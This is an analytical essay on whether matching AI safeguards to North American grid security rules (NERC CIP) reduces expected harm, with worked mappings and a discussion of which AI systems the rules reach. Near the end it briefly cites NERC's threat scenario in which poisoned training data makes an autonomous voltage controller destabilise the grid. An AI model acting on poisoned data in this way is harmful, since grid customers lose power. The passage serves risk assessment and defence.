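# Does Mapping AI Safeguards onto Existing Sectoral Compliance Regimes Produce Real Safety?

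## The question, and how grid security rules work

Electricity, banking and medicine each have a sectoral regime, meaning binding rules, inspectors and penalties that predate current AI. Governments and companies often propose to govern AI in these industries by adding safeguards, such as access limits, testing before release or a human override, to the existing rules. The North American electric grid is a good test of this approach because its mandatory security rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, have been enforced through audits and fines for years.

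Suppose a utility installs a machine-learning system in its control room. The software reads voltages, line flows and the weather forecast, and every few minutes it suggests an action to the operator, such as switching in a capacitor bank or reducing the flow on a line. The operator may follow the suggestion or ignore it. Shortly before the system goes live, the utility's compliance staff ask which existing rule covers it. Several rules seem to apply. One governs who may log in, another governs changes to control-room software, and a third governs what the utility must demand of its suppliers. The staff match each rule to a safeguard and write the matches down, and the system goes live. This matching is called a mapping, or a crosswalk. The question is whether it makes harm on the grid less likely or less severe, or only adds paperwork.

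This invented case is based on real advice. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) listed fitting AI into existing NERC and CIP frameworks as one way to mitigate its risks, alongside data governance and human review. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the grid standards, and Texas RE is one of the regional bodies that enforce them. Utilities have few other rules to fit AI into. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expected standards to fall behind adoption.

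### Real safety as a fall in expected harm

Real safety here means a measurable fall in expected harm, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequence. If harm can happen in several separate ways, expected harm is the sum of the products for each way, p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ and so on.

A utility can comply with every rule on the list without reducing the risk from bad suggestions, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the operator follows a bad suggestion in conditions absent from the model's training data, and that the resulting outage costs $50 million. The expected harm from this route is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million a year. To comply with the rules, the utility restricts log-ins, records the software version, trains the staff and vets the vendor, and the auditors find no violation. The expected harm is still $1 million a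 year, because none of these measures changes what the model suggests in an ice storm or limits how far the outage spreads. If the utility added a check that withholds suggestions when conditions stray too far from the training data, and the check cut the probability to 0.5%, the expected harm would fall to $250,000 a year, whether or not any rule required the check.

The same compliance work may well reduce other risks. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance that an intruder tampers with the model and causes the same outage, and that the access rules reduce it to 0.2%. The expected yearly loss from tampering then falls from $500,000 to $100,000. This is a real reduction in the risk from intruders, but a mapping that lists it under "AI risk" makes it easy to overlook the $1 million in expected loss that the rules leave unchanged.

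A utility also cannot determine whether it is safe by waiting to see if an outage occurs. If the yearly chance of an outage is 2%, ten years will pass without one about 82% of the time. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, the figure is about 95%. Ten years without an outage are likely in both cases, so evidence of real safety has to come from something other than the absence of disasters.

Expected harm is a demanding measure, but it is close to NERC's own stated aim. NERC's *Potential Options for Transforming the Reliability Standards Development Framework* (2025) gives the organisation's mission as the "effective and efficient reduction of risks" to the grid.

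### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section calls for an "Electric Reliability Organization" to develop mandatory, enforceable standards that include cybersecurity (FERC, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency in charge, certified NERC, a not-for-profit corporation, for this role in 2006. Canadian jurisdictions also recognise NERC, and its territory includes the northern part of Baja California in Mexico. The grid it oversees serves nearly 400 million people.

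Broadly, NERC develops standards and FERC decides whether to approve them. If FERC sees a gap, it can direct NERC to fill it. NERC enforces the approved standards under FERC's oversight, though FERC may also enforce them on its own. NERC relies for most daily monitoring and enforcement on six Regional Entities, each covering its own part of the continent: the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), ReliabilityFirst, SERC, Texas RE and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council. In Nova Scotia, for instance, NPCC carries out NERC's compliance programme under an agreement with the local utility.

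The rules bind registered entities, which FERC defines as the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system that perform specified reliability functions. In practice, these are utilities, generating companies and grid operators. NERC's registry listed 1,508 of them in June 2025. A company that only sells software to a utility performs none of these functions, so the rules do not bind it.

### How a standard comes into force

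A new standard starts with a formal request. A drafting team then writes the text, and NERC posts it for at least 45 days of public comment. Members of the industry's Registered Ballot Body may sign up to vote during the first 30 days, and they vote during the last ten. The ballot body has ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. Approval requires a quorum of 75% of those who signed up and a two-thirds majority, which NERC calculates by averaging the share of yes votes across segments. A hundred generating companies therefore carry no more weight than ten large customers, though a segment with fewer than ten voters counts for proportionally less. If the draft fails, the team revises it and repeats the process. A draft that passes usually goes to a final ballot, then to NERC's Board for adoption, and then to FERC, which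 must approve it before it can bind anyone in the United States.

The companies that will have to obey a rule have a large say in its wording. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) gives the ballot results for CIP-014-4, a revision of the rule on physical attacks against substations. FERC had ordered a review of the old version in December 2022. The first draft received 11.67% approval in the summer of 2024. Later drafts received 47.37% and 57.27%, and the fourth passed with 79.21% in May 2026. A firm order from FERC can speed up approval. In June 2025, FERC gave NERC a deadline to extend its rule on monitoring internal networks, and the draft received 84.33% approval on its first ballot the following January.

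NERC thinks the process is too slow. In 2024 its Board twice used a special power to complete standards that the ordinary process had failed to deliver. It had held that power for over a decade but had never used it before. NERC is now overhauling the process, and Mitchell (2026), in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, describes streamlined balloting and faster routes for urgent projects. The Board should see the revised rules of procedure in spring 2027. NERC is also exploring an AI tool that would write the "version zero" draft of a standard.

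AI has already prompted one set of proposed grid rules. NERC opened the project in March 2026, and in July FERC directed it to file standards for data centres and other "computational loads" (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposal had passed its final ballot by mid-October. It would apply to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent the proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But these rules treat AI as a very large, volatile consumer of electricity that can drop off the system in seconds. They do not cover a model that advises the control room, so compliance staff have to go back to the CIP standards for that.

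### What the CIP standards cover

Most CIP rules apply to BES Cyber Systems, which are groups of computers whose failure or misuse would quickly harm the bulk electric system (BES). Each system is rated high, medium or low impact, and the rating determines how many of the rules apply. FERC's notice lists fourteen standards.

| Standard | What it asks of a registered entity |
|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Identify its BES Cyber Systems and rate them by the harm their loss or misuse could do |
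| CIP-003 | Set security policies and make named people accountable for them |
| CIP-004 | Screen and train the people who have access |
| CIP-005 | Control electronic access through a defined network perimeter |
| CIP-006 | Control physical access |
| CIP-007 | Manage the security of each system by technical and procedural means |
| CIP-008 | Plan for cyber incidents, respond to them and report them |
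| CIP-009 | Plan how to recover a system after a failure |
| CIP-010 | Prevent and detect unauthorised changes, and assess vulnerabilities |
| CIP-011 | Protect sensitive information about the systems |
| CIP-012 | Protect real-time data that passes between control centres |
| CIP-013 | Manage cybersecurity risk from suppliers |
| CIP-014 | Identify and protect the substations and control centres where a physical attack could destabilise the grid |
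| CIP-015 | Watch internal network traffic for anomalies |

In FERC's summaries, many of the standards protect systems against "compromise" that could lead to mis-operation or instability. The threat they describe is someone breaking into sound software or altering it without permission. A model that gives poor advice while working exactly as installed doesn't fit this description well, because nobody has compromised anything. The table includes no check on whether the advice is good.

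FERC calls the standards objective-based, meaning that they state a required result and let utilities choose the technology and method. A utility could probably write a serious test of its AI model into its CIP procedures, but it could also write in very little. Either way, it will produce records, which are much of what an auditor later examines. FERC estimates the yearly information-collection burden of the CIP standards at 833,369 hours and about $64 million.

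### What AI does on the grid

Kroposki (2025) notes in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that energy systems have used AI for decades and that large language models are the recent addition. For safety, the important distinction is between systems that advise a person and systems that act on equipment themselves. Most documented uses in 2025 and 2026 are advisory.

Forecasting is the most settled of them. ERCOT, which operates the grid for about 90% of the Texas load, runs two machine-learning tools that predict how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead and update every hour. They average the forecasts of seven models and add a neural network for some extreme weather.

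Another use is anomaly detection. In August 2025, ERCOT was building a tool to find the causes of unusual market prices because its hand-written rules could miss some problems for more than six months. Utilities also fly drones along transmission lines and use image-recognition models to find defects.

Operator advice, the use in the opening case, was less advanced. ERCOT listed as a possibility a language model that would process sensor data and recommend emergency actions, including load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest). Dairyland Power Cooperative had gone further, though outside the control room. Stewart and colleagues describe its private generative system, VoltWrite, which field inspectors can consult through augmented-reality glasses and which Dairyland now offers to other rural cooperatives.

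Software used for voltage control would take actions itself. ERCOT's survey lists real-time control of voltage and frequency as a possible use of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, but not among the tools ERCOT runs. Stewart and colleagues argue that high-consequence actions, such as automatic protection of equipment, may need a fallback and a manual mode, while a customer's energy report does not need them.

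It can be hard to tell whether a model is advising or acting. In Dziho's outline of how a learned system is used, the model makes a prediction and an operator reviews it before anyone makes a decision. That review is useful if the operator has the time and knowledge to disagree. If an operator accepts every suggestion during a storm, the model is in effect making the decisions. Some outputs may never reach a person. ERCOT traced most of its pricing anomalies to faulty data entering the program that dispatches power plants, and a bad forecast fed straight into such a program would affect dispatch without an operator's review.

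Stewart and colleagues also point out that large utilities may build these systems themselves, while small ones tend to buy a product with the model already built in and seldom have the bargaining power to get it changed.

### How a learned system differs from a programmed one

Ordinary control software does what its programmers wrote, but a learned model gets its behaviour from data, and its code does not fully specify that behaviour. One of Dziho's teaching examples is to identify which points on a 180-point distribution network are under voltage stress. The conventional method solves the physical equations of the network to obtain a voltage for each point, then compares it with a threshold. An engineer who doubts an answer can retrace the calculation. Dziho used those answers as labels and trained a model to reproduce them from other facts, such as a point's position in the network and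 the local demand. Without being given a rule for what makes a point stressed, the model adjusted its internal numbers until its guesses fitted the examples. On 45 test points it was right 84% of the time, but it missed five of the 21 that were stressed. Those five misses can't be traced to a faulty line of code, because they came from what the model had and had not learned from the data.

Testers can find bugs in programmed software by comparing the code with its specification. A learned model's specification comes mostly from its training data, so the same code trained on data from different years may give different advice. A model may also fit the grid less well over time even if none of its files change. ERCOT warns that models need continual tuning because the grid keeps evolving.

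## How AI safeguards are matched to existing rules, and why

The utility's compliance staff turned to the CIP standards because they already had to follow them. The main argument for mapping is likewise that the rules are already in force, with compliance checks and penalties for violations.

### The case for using existing rules

If a utility's controls on who may log in to an AI model count as access controls under CIP, an auditor can ask for evidence of them at the next audit, and NERC can penalise the utility if they are missing. No new law is needed, and the large inspection system that a new AI regulator would have to build already exists. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, describes how grid companies keep evidence of compliance with more than 100 reliability standards, and how NERC and the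 Regional Entities review that evidence in samples or in full.

Existing regulators also know the physical hazards of their industries, which differ greatly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that when a model fails at a bank, a customer may get an unnecessary fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility may cut off power or water. A general AI regulator would have to learn how overloading affects a transmission line before it could judge whether a model's advice about that line was dangerous.

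Firms also want to avoid duplicate rules. If a separate AI regime had its own log-in rules, a utility would keep two sets of records about the same passwords. Many of the risks of an AI system are ordinary computer risks, and the existing remedies work on them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) makes this point about access control, auditing and encryption in operational technology, which means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all.

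Existing emergency plans can also limit the damage from AI failures that nobody foresaw, because crews restore power in much the same way whether an outage began with a lightning strike or a bad suggestion from a model. The plans therefore reduce expected harm even when they don't make failures less likely. CISA accordingly advises operators to add AI failures to their existing safety and incident response procedures.

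The last advantage is speed. A mapping doesn't change any rules, so it needs no industry ballot or FERC order. NERC's revised rule on physical attacks took more than three years to get from FERC's order to a successful ballot, while a compliance team could probably finish a mapping in weeks. Pendleton and colleagues stress timing. They compare the spread of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want safeguards in place before AI is so deeply embedded that removing it becomes too expensive.

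Supporters hold different versions of this view. Dziho's advice was specific to the NERC and CIP frameworks. Pendleton and colleagues argue more broadly for applying established resilience standards and practices to AI, and they address governments as well as companies. CISA tells operators to build AI assessments into their existing risk processes and consider existing regulations. But it also adds many measures specific to AI and warns that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has taken a similar approach to cybersecurity. According to KPMG, the preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile would apply two existing NIST frameworks to AI risks instead of creating a separate one.

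I find no weak link in the argument from authority, as far as it goes.

Mapping may be fast, but it changes no rule, so it cannot create a duty that the rules lack. If CIP does not require a utility to test a model's advice, matching "test the model's advice" to the nearest CIP requirement does not make the test mandatory. How much a mapping achieves therefore depends on how closely the safeguards match the existing rules.

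### How to make a mapping

The basic method is to list the safeguards, list the requirements, judge how each safeguard relates to each requirement, and record whatever is left over. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan set out NIST's version in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024). They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other material.

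Before comparing anything, the mapper is asked to write down who will use the mapping, why, what kinds of items it compares, in which direction it runs and how complete it will be. These choices affect the result. A compliance manager may want to know which CIP requirement supports each safeguard, while a safety engineer may want to know which safeguards will still be missing once the utility has fully complied. The level of detail also matters, because "manage AI risk" will match almost any security rule, while "withhold suggestions when the weather is outside the training data" will match very few.

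Scarfone and colleagues offer several styles for judging the pairs. The simplest is a crosswalk, which records only that two items are related. They warn that readers can't tell from a crosswalk whether the items are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. A more informative style uses five relationships from set theory, which apply to a safeguard and a rule as follows.

| Safeguard compared with rule | Meaning | Does obeying the rule supply the safeguard? |
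|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both require the same thing | Yes |
| Subset | The rule requires everything in the safeguard and more | Yes |
| Superset | The safeguard requires everything in the rule and more | Only partly |
| Intersects | They overlap, but each contains something the other lacks | Only partly |
| No relationship | They have nothing in common | No |

Obeying a rule guarantees a safeguard only when the rule requires everything the safeguard requires. Only the first two of the five rows meet this condition, but a crosswalk would show the first four as identical "matches".

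The mapper must also decide what kind of similarity to look for. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish between similar wording (syntactic), similar meaning (semantic) and similar results when someone carries the items out (functional). In their example, two NIST frameworks contain the same sentence about managing credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if the two words refer to the same people. The functional comparison matters most for safety, because harm depends on what the utility does rather than how the rule is phrased.

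These judgements are partly subjective, so Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the reason for each one and having other experts review a sample. They also suggest checking the pairs in both directions, because this can reveal relationships the mapper missed.

Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NERC CIP 2024* (2026) applies the method to CIP. It compares CIP requirements with a general catalogue of security controls and gives each pair a strength score. A score of 10 is easy to misread as meaning that a utility that meets the CIP requirement has also met the control. For example, CIP-003 requires a policy on personnel and training, and the mapping rates this as a subset of a broad control on personnel security, with a strength of 10. The CIP requirement fits entirely inside the control, but a utility that has met the requirement may have done only a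 small part of what the control covers.

NERC's *Benefits of Updated Mapping* (2021) describes a joint project with NIST to update a 2014 mapping between NERC's CIP standards and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of 108 desired security outcomes. The new spreadsheet lists matches in both directions and gives a justification for each. Eight of the framework's outcomes match a single requirement, CIP-010 R1. NERC hoped that utilities would use the extra guidance attached to those outcomes to improve their security as well as their compliance.

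That project is a good precedent for mapping security measures, but a weaker one for mapping AI safeguards. CIP and the Cybersecurity Framework are both about cybersecurity, so close matches are likely. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set theory style for similar lists that produce few "intersects" results. Some AI safeguards are familiar security measures, but others are quite different. A worked example shows how the mapping results differ between the two groups.

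### Seven safeguards for a control-room adviser

The machine-learning adviser from the opening example is assumed here to run inside a high-impact BES Cyber System, so the CIP rules apply in full. The grades below compare what would happen if the utility carried out the safeguard with what would happen if it carried out the rule.

| Safeguard | Closest CIP requirement | Relationship | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
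| Inventory: list every AI model and whatever relies on it | CIP-002 R1: "Identify each of the high impact BES Cyber Systems" | Intersects | Fair |
| Access to the model: admit only people who need to use or change it | CIP-004 R4: "authorize based on need" | Subset | Good |
| Approval of updates: have a responsible person approve each new version | CIP-010 R1: "Authorize and document changes" to the recorded software | Subset, if the record includes the model | Good |
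| Logging: record security events and the model's inputs and advice | CIP-007 R4: "Log events" such as log-ins and malicious code | Intersects | Good for security, poor for advice |
| Supplier checks: examine the vendor's security and the model's quality | CIP-013 R1: "identify and assess cyber security risk(s)" from vendors | Intersects | Fair |
| Behaviour testing: check that the advice is sound, including in unusual conditions | CIP-010 R1: check that security controls "are not adversely affected" by a change | No functional relationship | Poor |
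| Human override: let the operator reject the advice and run the grid without it | CIP-009 R1: plan how to recover a failed system | No functional relationship | Poor |

Access control matches well because a model is stored in files on a computer, and an intruder needs the same kind of access to replace those files as to alter any other program. CIP-004 also requires more than the safeguard does. Staff must complete security training before they receive access and repeat it at least every 15 months, and the utility must confirm their identity. A utility that does all this for the adviser's server makes tampering harder.

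Approval of updates matches existing rules nearly as well, provided the utility includes the model in its record of the system's software. The match covers only changes that somebody installs, so there is no update to approve if the grid changes and the model stays the same.

The two inventories differ in what the utility must list. CIP-002 requires it to identify systems by their impact on the grid, while CISA wants operators to list AI components and the other components that depend on them. The utility could comply with CIP-002 by listing its "energy management system" without recording that the system now contains a learned model or which control-room displays use the model's output. CIP-002 does not require a separate list of low-impact systems.

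Logging is split in the same way. The CIP-007 log would help investigators see who was logged in when an operator switched the wrong line, but it does not have to show what the AI adviser recommended or which readings the adviser had received. CISA asks for this information, with timestamps, and for the AI to have its own identity in the logs so that its decisions aren't mistaken for a person's. Without such a record, the utility may be unable to tell whether the model gave bad advice or the operator ignored good advice.

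Supplier checks under CIP-013 concern cybersecurity. They can reveal whether an AI vendor reports break-ins or verifies its software, which is useful, but a vendor with excellent security could still sell a model trained on data from a few mild winters. CISA recommends contracts that also require the vendor to explain its AI features, disclose signs that the AI may give improper advice, and let the operator disable those features.

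Behaviour testing shows why the choice of comparison matters. CIP-010 and the safeguard both involve testing a change, so a mapper who compared the wording would find an overlap, even though the tests check for different things. The CIP-010 test could show that the log-in controls still work after an update even if the updated model recommends the wrong action in every ice storm. CIP-010 requires utilities to try changes to high-impact systems in a test environment first. A utility could use the same environment to test the advice, but CIP-010 does not require it to.

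A proper behaviour test also needs information that a security test does not produce. CISA advises operators to learn when the system fails and to compare its false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose the adviser checks for voltage stress 1,000 times and stress is present in ten of those checks. It catches nine of the ten cases and raises a false alarm in only 2% of the other 990 checks. That is about 20 false alarms, so roughly two in three of its 29 alarms are wrong. Operators who see this every day may start to ignore the system, and could then miss a real warning.

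For human override, the nearest CIP rule covers recovery plans, which bring a failed system back into service. An operator whose adviser is giving bad advice needs to do almost the opposite and take it out of service, because restoring it from a backup would bring the same model back. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the utility returns to conventional automation or manual control. NERC's operating standards, which are separate from CIP, make transmission operators responsible for acting to keep the grid reliable. A wider mapping could count this duty as partial support for an override, but the duty does not ensure that the operator has a practised way of working without the adviser.

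The good matches all concern who can reach the system and what they install on it. The match is poor where a safeguard depends on whether the system's advice is right. Three of the seven safeguards have both well-matched and poorly matched parts. A mapping that records the poorly matched parts shows the utility which protections it would have to add voluntarily. If the mapping records only the good matches, a manager might reasonably conclude that CIP-010 covers testing.

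### What "percent covered" measures

Some compliance vendors reduce a mapping to a single percentage. TheArtOfService's *NERC CIP vs NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* reports 38% coverage between the CIP standards and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The vendor's reverse comparison, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) vs NERC CIP*, reports 10%.

Both figures come from the same five matches. The vendor divides CIP into eight controls, three of which (about 38%) match something in the AI framework. It divides the AI framework into 52 controls, five of which (about 10%) match something in CIP. A utility that wants to know how much of the AI framework its CIP work already covers needs the 10% figure. The 38% figure, which measures the overlap as a share of CIP, is much less useful.

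Even the 10% may be too high. One of the five matches links AI impact assessment with CIP's rules on system security and configuration changes. The vendor doesn't specify the type of relationship, so a reader cannot tell whether the two are equivalent or related only in that both deal with risk. The first comparison's counts are also inconsistent, with five mapped controls and three gaps in the headline but three mapped controls and five gaps in the text.

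The same vendor's comparison of CIP with a cybersecurity framework gives more reason for doubt. TheArtOfService's *Does NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 cover NERC CIP?* again reports 38% coverage, based on the same three CIP controls. A cybersecurity framework ought to match cybersecurity rules much better than an AI framework does. The vendor found no direct matches and inferred the three from links to a third standard. It lists CIP's personnel and training rule as something the Cybersecurity Framework does not cover, although the framework has a category called "Awareness and Training". The vendor does explain that coverage differs by direction and that a match does not prove compliance. It also discloses that it has verified only 531 of its 332,959 mappings, or about 0.16%, against their source documents.

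Even with better data, the percentage covered would depend on what the mapper counts as a match. CIP covers two of the seven safeguards above, or 29%, if only full matches count, and five, or 71%, if partial matches count as well. A mapper who also accepted the overlap in wording on testing as a match would report six, or 86%.

None of these figures measures the reduction in harm. In the opening example, the access rules reduced only the expected loss from tampering and left the $1 million from bad advice unchanged, so the total fell from $1.5 million to $1.1 million, or by about 27%. This is close to the strictest coverage figure only by coincidence. If the expected loss from bad advice were $10 million, the same rules would reduce the total by less than 4%, but every coverage percentage would stay the same. A coverage percentage counts an inventory list and a working override equally, regardless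 of how much each reduces the risk.

### The guidance from NIST and CISA

Both NIST and CISA have begun to address the safeguards that fit CIP badly. In April 2026, NIST published *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for a guide to applying its AI risk framework to infrastructure. NIST intends the guide to help operators choose risk management practices and then explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

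Several of the note's examples concern how a system behaves. One is a plant-monitoring system that somebody watches for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity", which is similar to the ice-storm check for the control-room adviser. Another is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. In the note, NIST also calls for rigorous testing and fail-safe operation, and asks the industry which existing policies "need to be reinterpreted" before they can apply meaningfully to AI. NIST appears not to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026, so operators know what it should cover but have no finished practices to follow.

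The CISA guidance, published in December 2025, is much more detailed. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it away from live equipment, then on more realistic systems, and only then in production. Once the AI is running, they should watch for drift and keep people involved in important decisions. CISA is especially cautious about systems that act on equipment directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. CISA also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

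A utility that followed this advice would cover most of what the CIP mapping leaves out, but it is not required to. NIST describes its profile as practices for operators "to consider", and CISA states in its disclaimer that "All actions taken under this document are voluntary." The Energy Department's new guide to cloud security for the energy sector is also voluntary. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) notes that the guide mentions NERC CIP only once.

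Matching voluntary guidance to a binding rule does not make the guidance binding. If the utility matches CIP-007 with CISA's advice to record a model's inputs and outputs, the auditor can still demand only the security event log that CIP-007 requires.

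## Which AI systems the grid rules reach

A safeguard matched to a CIP rule is compulsory only where the rule applies. The mapping of the seven safeguards assumed that the control-room adviser ran inside a high-impact BES Cyber System. Its two good matches, on access and on approval of updates, depend on CIP-004 and CIP-010, which apply only to systems rated high or medium impact. If the adviser ran on a low-impact system, the utility could keep both rows in its mapping, but an auditor could not enforce them.

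Utilities rate their own systems under CIP-002. ReliabilityFirst's compliance guide, *CIP low impact from the ground up*, covers the steps in the order the standards' wording requires.

### From a device to a rating

The utility begins with its Cyber Assets, which are programmable electronic devices and the software and data in them. A model is software and data, so the utility classifies only the computer that runs it, not the model itself.

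It then decides which of these devices are BES Cyber Assets. Under the definition that NERC (2024) lists as currently approved, a device qualifies if its being "unavailable, degraded, or misused" would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes of when the device was needed, worked wrongly or failed to work. Losing that equipment must also affect the reliable operation of the bulk system. The definition disregards redundancy, so a utility can't exclude a device by arguing that a second line or transformer would take over. The time limit dates back to at least 2013, when FERC described it in a rule in the Federal Register (2013).

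The word "degraded" matters for AI because it covers more than attacks. If a model's advice gets worse because the grid has changed, the computer running it is arguably degraded, and the utility has to consider the consequences. Poor performance can help bring a computer under the CIP standards, even though the rules that then apply are mostly about intruders and unauthorised changes.

Next, the utility groups its BES Cyber Assets into BES Cyber Systems by the reliability tasks they perform. It has some freedom in how it groups them, so it could treat the adviser's server as a separate system or as part of a larger one.

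The last step is the impact rating, which depends on the facility that the system serves.

| Rating | Examples | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centres of reliability coordinators, which oversee whole regions, and of the largest grid operators | Nearly all the CIP cybersecurity standards |
| Medium | Plants of 1,500 MW or more at one site, substations at 500 kV or above, and many smaller control centres | Most of the same standards, with exceptions |
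| Low | Every other BES Cyber System | Mainly a short set of basic protections in CIP-003 |

At a large power plant, only control systems that could affect 1,500 MW at once are rated medium-impact. A plant with separate controls for each generating unit may have no medium-impact system at all. If its owner installed one AI optimiser to run all the units together, the optimiser could create a medium-impact system.

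The rating does not depend on how well the software works, so an erratic model at a small substation is rated low and a simple, very reliable program in a regional control centre is rated high. This makes sense for a rule about break-ins, since an intruder who takes over either computer can do whatever the equipment allows. The rating is a weaker guide to the risk from a model's own mistakes, because that risk also depends on how often the model makes them.

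### Four AI systems under CIP-002

Automatic voltage control is the easiest case. Suppose a program trained by reinforcement learning operates capacitor banks and tap changers (devices that adjust a transformer's voltage) without an operator's approval. A bad command changes the voltage almost at once, so the computer running it meets the 15-minute test. That computer's rating could be high in a major control centre, medium at a 500 kV substation and low at a small 138 kV one.

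The local distribution network mostly lies outside the bulk electric system. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the newest version of the standard, covers only particular equipment there, such as a control system that can cut off 300 MW or more of load without an operator starting the process. A learned voltage controller on neighbourhood feeders would usually fall outside the standard, even if it made the same kind of decision as the one at the 500 kV substation.

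The control-room adviser is harder to classify because the definition leaves open whether a device counts when a human decision comes between it and the harm. A utility could argue that the adviser can't harm anything, because it only displays text and a trained operator decides whether to act on it. If it fails, the operator still has the ordinary screens and alarms. But an operator who receives a bad suggestion at 2:00 may act on it at 2:03 and overload a line by 2:10, well within the limit. NERC's older guidance on CIP-002 also counts situational awareness, the operators' picture of the grid, among the functions that BES Cyber Systems support.

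I think the second reading is better when operators rely on the advice in real time. The utility must assess what would happen if the device were misused, and misusing a tool that operators trust during a storm could do real damage. The first reading is more convincing for a new tool that operators consult occasionally and check against other instruments. But operators can come to trust a tool more without any change to the computer, and nobody may think to reclassify it.

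Whether the rules cover the adviser can depend largely on where it runs. If its server is inside the same protected network as a high-impact control system, the server counts as a "Protected Cyber Asset" under CIP, and many of the high-impact rules apply even if it doesn't meet the 15-minute test. If the utility instead copies the grid data to its office network and runs the adviser there, the rules no longer apply on that basis, even though the operator could see the same advice on a screen in the same room.

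A day-ahead forecast will usually fail the test, because if a model underestimates tomorrow evening's demand, operators have hours in which newer forecasts may reveal the error. But the test measures how quickly harm follows, and an error that takes hours to cause harm can still be large. By the time operators see that demand will be higher, it may be too late to start a plant that needs twelve hours to warm up.

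Utilities and auditors could also disagree about when the clock starts. A utility would likely count from when the model produced the forecast. An auditor could argue that the forecast is "required" when the dispatch software reads it, perhaps a day later and minutes before the software sends instructions to power plants. The auditor's argument is stronger the closer the forecast is to real time. A forecast that fed an automatic dispatch program every five minutes would be hard to exclude from the rules.

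The vendor of the cloud model isn't a registered entity, so any duty falls on the utility. If the model sent live commands to transmission equipment, its failure would have the same effect whether it ran in the control centre or in a data centre in another state. If the rules are read by function, the cloud server should therefore count as a BES Cyber Asset. But the utility would then have to prove, among other things, that it controlled physical access to a building it doesn't run and to machines it may share with other customers.

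Most utilities can avoid the problem by using cloud models only for analysis, maintenance and planning, since those uses generally don't meet the 15-minute test. The CIP rules on sensitive information may still apply to network diagrams or security details that the utility sends to the vendor, so the rules can protect the data going into a model while leaving its advice unregulated.

### Most grid technology is outside the higher ratings

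NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026), which examined whether the CIP standards still provided adequate baseline protection, found that most of the operational technology used to generate, transmit and balance power is now outside high- and medium-impact coverage. The share within that coverage is smaller than it was a decade ago and is still shrinking. FERC has likewise noted that most BES Cyber Systems are low impact and face fewer cybersecurity requirements.

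The grid increasingly consists of smaller parts, which can fall below the thresholds in the rules. A single 1,500 MW plant can qualify for a medium rating, but twenty 100 MW solar plants may all be rated low, even though they total 2,000 MW. Smaller solar, wind and battery plants have recently had to register with NERC as "Category 2" resources, but they remain below the threshold for the CIP standards. NERC also points to manufacturers and service companies that can operate generating equipment remotely without being registered themselves. Mandatory coverage also has gaps for data centres, electric vehicle chargers and companies that control thousands of home batteries.

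NERC is concerned that an attacker could compromise many small sites together. AI could disrupt many sites at once without an attacker. Stewart and colleagues found that small companies are especially likely to buy a finished product. If the twenty solar plants all bought the same control model, a faulty update or weather unlike anything in its training data could disrupt all of them on the same afternoon. The impact ratings would still treat them as twenty separate, minor facilities.

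NERC lists several basic controls, including configuration management and asset inventories, that remain optional for low-impact systems even after the latest revision of CIP-003. A utility would need these controls to know where its AI models are and who has changed them. Some low-impact utilities apply them anyway.

### How NERC scored the risk to AI

The Roadmap also gives a rare official estimate of how AI compares with other threats to grid security. NERC staff and Regional Entity experts began with 34 risks and asked the industry to rank them in July 2025. They then dropped those that seemed less serious and scored the remaining 22.

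Only one of the 34 was specifically about AI, and NERC called it "Targeting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Capabilities". In its example, an attacker poisons a training dataset, and an autonomous voltage system then moves transformer tap changers back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power. NERC did not score cases where outdated training data or bad design causes the same oscillation. A security review has good reason to concentrate on attackers, but a utility that relies on this one to assess its AI risk will miss drift and ordinary error.

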